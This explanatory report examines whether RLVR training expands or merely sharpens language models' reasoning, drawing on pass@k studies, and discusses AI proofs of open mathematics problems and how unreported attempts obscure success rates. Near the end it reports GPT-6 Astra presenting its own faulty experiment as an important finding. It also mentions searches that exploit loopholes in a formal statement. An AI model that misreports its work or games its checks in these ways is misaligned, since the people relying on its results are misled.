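Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. They sampled 128 attempts at each problem in most of the mathematics sets and 1,024 at each AIME and AMC competition problem.

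The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128, or roughly 24 problems. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong AIME results, began with leads of nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 but lost them as k rose. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a wrong program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

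Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six versions of RLVR, which differ mainly in how they use rewards to update the model. They tested the resulting models on 821 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH.

| Omni-MATH test problems, per cent | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
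| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 |

Training more than doubled the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1), while coverage with 256 attempts (pass@256) stayed within about two points of the base model's. Three of the six versions had slightly higher coverage than the base model. Coverage clearly declined only with longer training. After 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 had risen to 28.3% and pass@256 had fallen to 63.9%, 5.2 points below the base model's.

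The trained models' pass@1 was still 41 to 45 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if RLVR only makes occasional successes reliable, training had closed less than a third of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and its pass@256.

The base model's attempts also vary more than the trained models', which helps when one success is enough. To see whether this explained the gap, Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' temperature until their output was about as random as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly, but the base model still led at large k.

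### Are the trained model's solutions already in the base model?

Totals alone don't show whether the trained model solved any problems that the base model missed. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve.

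The AIME totals may include lucky guesses, because guessing a random whole number from 0 to 999 1,024 times per problem would solve about 19 of the 30. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each, and 24 of those problems had at least one sound chain. For the trained model, 23 out of 25 did.

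The AIME analysis first excluded 12 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Of the other 18, the base model solved seven at a rate below 5%. One of the seven was unclear, and the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of the remaining six. The trained model did so for four out of six. These numbers are small, but they show that a base model can reason its way to some answers that it rarely gives.

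Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model would write the trained model's actual solutions. They measured perplexity, which shows how surprising a model finds a text. For an answer of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(token | question and earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 2 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as coin tosses. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of its range for its own answers, so the trained model's solutions looked like ones the base model was already likely to generate.

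This test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so it can miss a single decisive step. If the base model gave one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million instead of near certainty, it would almost never write that solution, but the perplexity would rise by only 1.4%.

### The contrast with distillation

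In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built from it, one trained with RLVR and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model had clearly higher coverage than the base model at every k. They conclude that distillation gives a model new reasoning patterns, while RLVR keeps it within the base model's limits.

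RLVR gave the model only a right-or-wrong signal for each answer, whereas distillation gave it full solutions from R1, a much larger model. R1 had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether R1 got its useful patterns from that training or already had them.

### What the conclusion requires

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes correct reasoning paths more likely without adding new ones, so the base model's ability sets a limit on the trained model's. That conclusion needs several premises:

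1. When a model gets a right answer after many attempts, it has usually reasoned correctly at least once. The hand checks and the programming tests support this.
2. A few hundred attempts are enough to show what a model can solve. After 256 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
3. Training adds very few problems that the base model could not solve. The lists of solved problems support this for one mathematics set and a sample of programming problems.
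4. The base model would write the trained model's solutions, including their unusual steps. The only direct evidence is the perplexity test.
5. The training runs they tested show what RLVR can do in general.

Critics have mainly attacked the claims about sound reasoning, newly solved problems and how representative the training runs were.

### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. On one AIME problem, the base model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480. On another, it set up a calculation but wrote the correct answer, 104, without carrying the calculation out. It may have remembered that answer from its training data.

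One proposed measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are right. It is otherwise the same as pass@k.

Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model on five math benchmarks, with k up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each chain of thought three times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 problems, which were published too late to be in the base model's training data. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

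The lead over the base model at k = 1,024 is the strongest part of this evidence. If the judge often approved flawed chains, the base model would have many chances to benefit, and the gap should close. But the judge could also have been too strict. Its instructions were to look for missing steps, so it may have rejected sound solutions that skipped some, and a base model has not been trained to write out its work in full. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand, mainly on difficult problems.

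They also prove that RLVR can favor sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Suppose that a model writes a sound chain with probability c. A sound chain leads to the right answer with probability α, and a flawed one with a smaller probability β. With many attempts per question, the average advantages under GRPO are

sound chain: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed chain: −c(α − β) / σ

σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If c is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, a sound chain gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and a flawed one about −0.36. Training then tends to make sound chains more common.

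The proof doesn't count against the sharpening hypothesis, because it describes how training makes existing sound chains more frequent. If c is zero, training has no sound chains to reinforce. The process was also incomplete when Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

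### Longer training and combined skills

Another reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model for longer than usual, suggests that earlier experiments often kept to one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model could really explore. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. This is mixed evidence for its claim that longer training expands what a model can solve.

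More training steps on the same problems are unlikely to be enough, since coverage fell during the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues. A wider range of tasks may matter more. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Its developers reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024. The model's lead was especially persistent on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test where guessing helps little.

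RLVR could also add ability by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any practical experiment to record a success. If practice on easier problems made each step 90% reliable, the model would solve the whole problem about 35% of the time.

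In this example, making the model reliable on the parts adds ability on the whole task. It also shows why the limit on RLVR is weaker than it first seems. Training can reinforce a correct answer only if the current model produces it, but the model changes from round to round, so a solution that was far too rare to find in round 1 may first appear in round 5,000.

The argument depends on whether skills learned on easier problems carry over to harder ones. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues listed learning and combining skills as a possible way past the limits they had found. They cited a controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025), and advised training on problems at the edge of what the model can do.

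### Problems gained and lost during training

A model can start solving some problems and stop solving others while its overall score falls. To separate the gains from the losses, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 problems from MATH, then gave it 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

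| Result with 256 attempts per problem | Problems |
|---|---|
| Unsolved by the base model | 265 |
| Of those 265, solved after 2 epochs | 70 |
| Of those 265, solved after 20 epochs | 38 |
| Solved by the base model | 711 |
| Of those 711, unsolved after 20 epochs | 152 |

By the end of training, the model solved 38 problems that the base model had missed but no longer solved 152 that the base model had solved. The gains contradict the strict claim that a trained model solves only what its base model solved in the same number of attempts, but some of them must be due to chance. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is one in 256, it has a 37% chance of missing the problem in one set of 256 attempts and a 63% chance of solving it in the next, without any training.

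Of the 38 problems solved only after training, 21 were solved just once and only three were solved five or more times. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if training had no effect, a problem with five successes across both tests would have all five in the later test about 3% of the time. With hundreds of problems, a few such cases could still be luck. One problem was solved at least ten times after training, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

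The losses are better established than the gains. Thirty-two of the lost problems had at least five correct attempts before training, while only three gains were that large. If success rates had not changed, gains and losses of that size should have been about equally common.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. If a model has a 1/8 chance of solving a problem on one attempt, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. Their RLVR runs drew eight attempts per problem, so when even one of the eight succeeded, further training on that problem could probably add almost nothing to pass@256. Most updates still went to such problems, and these updates concentrated the model on the solutions it already favored. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

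The researchers then updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts. They gave each failed attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so even eight failures could push the model away from the answers it had tried. Training this way raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder test sets.

They also developed a method that gives more weight to problems that could still add to coverage. Compared with the base model, it raised pass@1 by about 9 points on OlympiadBench and 13 on Minerva, and left pass@256 almost unchanged on both. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. So the method mostly prevented a loss of coverage.

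Some of the usual gain in pass@1 may have little to do with reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was correct, the base model's scores improved on every test set. They suggest that short RLVR runs partly teach a model to put its answer where the grading program checks for it.

### Solutions at the edge of the base model's reach

Of the 152 problems the model lost, 120 were ones it had barely been able to solve before training, with at most four correct attempts out of 256. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation for such losses. Zhou defines "boundary" problems as those the base model solves on roughly 0.2% to 10% of its attempts.

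If the success rate is 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Under GRPO, such a group gives the model no information about which solution is right. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model's output less varied, so the rare correct solution can disappear before training reinforces it often enough.

Zhou reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary problems by 39 points. Keeping the model close to its base version on problems with no success in eight base-model attempts prevented nearly all of the loss. However, Zhou's numbers have serious problems. Zhou counts an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems in total, although the total should include the boundary problems. Four scores from one of Zhou's GRPO runs also match, to the decimal, the scores that Yue and colleagues had already published for theirs. Until someone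 explains these figures, the losses that Yuan and colleagues counted are better evidence that rare solutions are the most likely to be lost.

### A curriculum with a teacher

If RLVR learns little from problems that a model always fails, a teacher could supply the first solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method repeats three steps for three rounds:

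1. Draw 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones that the model solves rarely or never.
2. Train the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for problems near that limit.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current ability.

Average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose 9.8 points above the starting models' average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Summed over the five models, 538 problems were unsolved before training. Training made 226 of them solvable, but 38 problems that had been solved before training no longer were.

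This looks like a large expansion, but reinforcement learning did not produce it alone. The teacher's solutions added a small amount of distillation, and Cai and colleagues did not test how the model would have performed with those solutions but without the GRPO stage. Their result fits the view that RLVR can build on a new solution once the model has some chance of producing it.

One starting model's scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was trained to imitate a version of R1, and R1 solved about 80% of the AIME 2024 problems on single attempts. In this study, the smaller model solved none of them with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. Guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would solve about 23% with 256 attempts. The most likely explanation is that a length limit cut off the model's long chains of thought. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning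 to finish within the limit.

The published tables are also inconsistent on some single-attempt scores. One lists a pass@1 of 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 after the curriculum, while another lists 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two.

### Sharpening a base model by sampling alone

If RLVR mainly sharpens a model, it should be possible to get similar results without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by changing how they drew answers from a base model. They sampled from what they call the power distribution, in which

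new probability of an answer ∝ (base model's probability of the whole answer)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When α is greater than 1, answers that were already likely become much more likely. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that this differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40%. After A, it chooses among ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 6%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that complete answer has a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 1/4, the model starts with A 84% of the time. The power distribution with α = 4 instead gives the B answer a probability of 99.5%, because it is the most likely complete answer.

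Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard statistical method, because calculating it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. The program writes part of an answer, picks a point in it, and rewrites the text from there. It then accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favors text to which the base model assigns a higher probability, and repeats the process many times.

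Karan and Du's method needs no training, answer key or separate scorer. They report that its accuracy on a single answer roughly matched that of a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes exceeded it. So on the tasks they tested, much of the gain usually credited to reinforcement learning was already available from the base model's own probabilities. This is good evidence for the sharpening hypothesis.

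Reinforcement learning may still do something else. Two methods can reach the same average by solving different problems, and similar accuracy on single answers is weak evidence about the hardest problems either one can solve. The sampling method also rewrites each answer many times, so it replaces one-time training with extra computation on every question. *Power-SMC* (2026) reduces the time by a factor of 7 to 40 at similar accuracy.

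The method also works only if the base model tends to give correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a test on Qwen3-4B-Base found little benefit on hard problems:

| Single-attempt accuracy, per cent | AIME 2022–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Always taking the likeliest token | 11.1 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Power sampling | 10.0 | 13.8 |

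Power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and nearly doubled the share that ended in repetition. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors likely text can get stuck in it.

Power sampling seems to matter mostly at a few points in an answer. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, report that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly where the model is unsure how to continue. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that applying power sampling only at selected points left pass@1 at about 10% but lowered pass@16 from 30.0% to 24.2%. Sharpening can therefore reduce coverage even without training.

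According to that paper's subtitle, reinforcement learning contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make". If so, a trained model's solution could look ordinary for almost its whole length and still be one that the base model would almost never complete. The perplexity test could easily miss this difference.

### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and relatively little reinforcement learning. The 450-step GRPO run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 attempts, while DeepSeek used about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Frontier models have probably been trained on far more.

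In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues reported that the pattern also held in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a June 2025 model that they describe as near the frontier and trained purely with RLVR. They still limit their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community and leave open whether better methods could produce new strategies.

Some of the causes should apply at any scale. A small group of attempts will usually miss a solution that appears once in a thousand, and repeated updates on familiar problems can narrow any model's output. But a stronger base model solves more of its hard training problems at least once, so RLVR has more correct answers to reinforce. Training on many kinds of task also gives the model more skills to combine.

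The largest effects of reinforcement learning may also lie outside competition mathematics. Yue and colleagues print two successful AIME solutions from a 7B base model, each only about 1,000 tokens long. On tasks with dozens of dependent steps, a model that can't correct its mistakes would need an impractical number of attempts. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to keep working and fix its errors over 100,000 tokens, it could make such tasks feasible for the first time. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) provides a hint of this. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, base models caught up on mathematics problems, but highly complex puzzles showed a different pattern.

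OpenAI's results from the 2024 informatics olympiad also suggest that reinforcement learning added ability. o3 scored about 396 with 50 submissions per problem, while a specially trained version of o1 scored 362 with 10,000. If o3's training had only made o1's existing solutions more frequent, o1 should have come closer with 200 times as many submissions. But o1 had also been through reinforcement learning, and the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

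A company could run a much better test on its own base and trained models. It would give both the same total number of tokens, use new problems that require long solutions, and check the results with a proof checker like Lean, where guessing doesn't help. It would also retest the base model on every problem that only the trained model solved, to rule out bad luck in the first sample. Outside researchers can't do this for models whose base versions are private.

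## What do AI results on open problems show about repeated attempts?

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. After testing o1 in September 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, concluded that a system with a variable amount of test-time compute has no single objective score. In December it published two scores for OpenAI's next model, o3, on 100 tasks it had not made public. o3 solved 75.7% of them with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The smaller run cost about $20 a task. The larger run used 172 times as much computation, which would cost about $3,400 a task at the same rate.

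Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the test. Companies have since moved their largest searches to open problems in mathematics, where there are no known answers to check against.

### A proof checker in place of an answer key

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. The checker confirms that every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this check far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

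Because Lean rejects essentially every wrong proof, a system can pick out a correct proof if any of its k attempts produces one. Pass@k therefore measures how often a user would receive a correct proof. If a model proves a theorem only once in 1,000 attempts, the remaining question is whether the proof is worth the compute needed to find it.

On an open problem, nobody knows the success rate per attempt, p, before the first success. The statement may be false and so have no proof, or the model may be unable to find any proof. After a thousand failures, nobody can tell those cases from a success rate of one in 10,000.

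People must also check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. This takes much less work than checking the proof, because they only have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof's steps with several proof checkers, so every checker would have to miss an error in the steps for it to go undetected.

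A paper in English can still claim more than its Lean proof establishes. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. It also quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. A computer had checked the Lean proofs, but a reader still had to judge whether they matched the printed papers.

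### The unit-distance proof

The most informative case is a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A well-chosen square grid gives a number that grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and more precisely that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found better arrangements (*An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI, 2026). For infinitely many values of n, these have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs of points one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The square grid is related to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i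 is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs one unit apart.

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search through proof strategies. It ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced a proof for this one, which outside mathematicians then checked. Experts can't read thousands of candidate proofs, so a search of the kind that Lean allows would have needed some other way to filter them first.

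The announcement does not say how many attempts came before the successful one. But after checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute and published the results as a chart. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, the chart shows that the internal model solved the problem only half the time even with the largest token budget.

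A 50% success rate is high for a problem that had been open for 80 years. At that rate, the model needs two attempts on average, and at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time. The later measurement makes it very unlikely that the original proof was a rare accident for a model running at the largest compute budget.

A single success with an unknown number of attempts can't support that conclusion. If a model succeeds on its only attempt, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 5%. With 10,000 attempts, a model with a success rate of 0.03% would succeed at least once 95% of the time. When the number of attempts is unknown, one success therefore shows little more than that the success rate is above zero. If researchers make 20 fresh attempts and ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 27% to 73%, however many attempts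 came before the first proof.

The measurement still covers only one problem, which OpenAI chose because a model had already solved it, so it could overstate the chance of success on the next problem. Suppose that, in a collection of 100 problems, a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and each of the other 99 once in 1,000 attempts. If it tries each problem once, a success is about five times as likely to come from the easy problem as from all the others together. Researchers who then measured the success rate on the solved problem would probably find 50%, although the average over the collection is 0.6%.

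### Persistence and hints

Part of the model's advantage on the unit-distance problem was that it kept going. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had briefly considered a similar approach. He dropped it because that type of technique "consumes much time and frequently doesn't work out", as Understanding AI quotes him. He told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that AI systems can try all the known methods and persist longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed.

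An approach with a 2% chance of working may not justify months of a mathematician's effort, but a company that can run 100 independent attempts in parallel has an 87% chance of at least one success. Some problems may therefore have stayed open because trying such approaches would have taken people too much time, and a model can solve them without having better ideas than the experts. But the proof still required a long, correct argument in a branch of mathematics far from the original question, which blind guessing would not produce.

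A hint can replace many attempts. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. Suppose a model chooses the right approach in one of 200 attempts and completes the proof half the time when it does. Without help, it succeeds once in 400 attempts. If someone tells it the approach, it succeeds once in two. Success with a hint is good evidence that the model can carry out an argument, but weak evidence that it would have found the argument in a reasonable number of tries.

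### What is known about the autumn 2026 proofs

OpenAI published the most detailed figures for its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem, which carries a $1 million Millennium Prize, is to determine whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can.

The effort started on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's totals:

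| | Messages between agents | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 2.7 million | about 130 billion |
| All problems, including Navier–Stokes | 4.9 million | about 300 billion |

The agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the work involved about 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, though the internal model may have cost more or less to run.

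The pass@k formula shouldn't be used here with k = 10,000, because it assumes that no attempt can see the others. OpenAI's agents exchanged millions of messages, and the company pooled insights from separate groups and guided the successful group with follow-up prompts. One agent could continue from another's partial result, as a single long chain of thought continues from its earlier steps. The whole project is a better unit to count. Six prize problems were still open at the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI tried all six and announced a solution to one. More than half the tokens went to the other five.

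Anthropic's result on 3-SAT took far fewer tokens. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper doesn't give the number of runs. At about five dollars for 128,000 tokens, the price of a maximum-length reply from Claude Fable 5.2, 14 million tokens would cost about $550. A thousand runs of that length would cost about $550,000, much less than OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes, so a company could easily afford 999 failed runs before a success like this one.

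An internal model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result at about the same time. Two lucky successes in the same month are less likely than one, so this makes it more plausible that the best models of October 2026 could solve the problem fairly often. We can't infer a success rate from this, because OpenAI may also have made many attempts.

*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence found its proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Its research system used an Anthropic model that is not available to the public. The known figure is the time spent on this run, and a second run could have taken a week or failed.

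### The Riemann hypothesis and human steering

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved much more human direction than the 3-SAT algorithm did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of the work. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One of Claude's contributions was the length of a chain of transformations on which the argument depends. Alpöge's timeline of the advances runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

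The proof therefore shows what Claude and an expert number theorist could do together. Alpöge could see when a line of work was promising and redirect the model, which reduces the number of attempts needed, as a hint would. We can't tell from this success how often Claude would have proved the hypothesis alone, or how often another mathematician would have succeeded with Claude.

In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude did not prove it, but an unreleased research version improved a longstanding result on a related question, raising the proven minimum for the fraction of those points that behave as Riemann predicted. Anthropic adds that Claude was skeptical of its finding at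 first and reached it after some encouraging prompts. The company published detailed transcripts, so readers can see how much those prompts contributed.

OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium Prize problem, so it must have included the Riemann hypothesis too. The public record therefore contains at least two failed efforts before the successful one, with different models and different amounts of human help.

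In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that this proof differs from the earlier ones. Before it, he writes, people could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for. This is a good answer to the worry about choosing the problem after the fact, but it doesn't show how many attempts were made, because a company can name a target in advance and then try as often as it likes.

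### Counting the failures

To learn how often AI systems solve open problems, researchers have to choose a list, run a system on all of it and report every outcome. Google DeepMind did this with the Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a research agent on 700 problems that an online database listed as open. The agent checked its own results in ordinary language, and mathematicians then judged the 212 candidate solutions that remained.

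Of the 200 candidates that could be clearly graded, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but solved a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have intended, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 were real solutions, covering about 2% of the 700 problems. Eight of these were already in the published literature, so the agent apparently found new solutions to five problems, less than 1% of the total.

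Misreadings like those of the 50 problems can also affect searches that use Lean. If someone translates a problem into Lean carelessly and leaves a loophole, Lean will accept a proof that exploits it, because the proof is valid for the statement as written. A loophole is often easier to find than a real proof, so a search with thousands of attempts is likely to find it first.

Most announcements are harder to interpret because they give only the number of successes. Understanding AI mentions two examples from Google. In one, four mathematicians studied AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. In the other, Google announced two days after OpenAI's May announcement that its own system had solved nine open Erdős problems. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, which mathematicians now call "The Drop".

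| Effort | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve study, November 2025 | 67 | Improved on known results in some cases |
| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems, early 2026 | 700 | 13 solved, 5 of them apparently for the first time |
| Google, Erdős problems, May 2026 | Not given | 9 solved |
| OpenAI, Millennium Prize problems, September 2026 | 6, and a few others | 1 of the 6 solved |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Not given | 706 results |

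Suppose one company's AI system tries 1,000 open problems and solves 1% of them, while another's tries 20 and solves half. Each company can announce ten new theorems, but a reader who sees only the theorems can't tell which system has the 50% success rate, which matters to anyone choosing a system for a new problem.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. When success rates are low, doubling the number of attempts at each problem nearly doubles the expected number of solutions, even if the model has not changed. A rising count of solved problems can therefore come from better models, larger budgets or longer lists of problems. Using famous problems reduces this ambiguity slightly, because some of them, such as the Millennium Prize problems, form a fixed list that a company can't lengthen.

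Unreported failures do not make a proof in Lean any less valid. In fields such as medicine, by contrast, a researcher who tests 20 useless drugs and publishes the one apparent success misleads readers about that drug. In mathematics with a proof checker, selective publication misleads readers only about the system that found the proof, including how much it would cost to use on other problems.

### Work that no program can check

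Most professional work has no automatic checker like Lean. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

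When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Lean rejects a proof that contains a false step, but this experiment had no such checker, so the mistake ended up in the conclusions. A second attempt would have helped only if someone could tell which of the two reports was sound.

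Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tested six newer models in November and that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

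Those two habits remove most of the benefit of repeated attempts. A model that stops at its first attempt has no others to choose from. If it made 1,000 attempts and ranked them itself, its preference for its own weaker work could lead it to pass over the best one. A person could choose instead, but reading 1,000 research reports would take longer than writing one.

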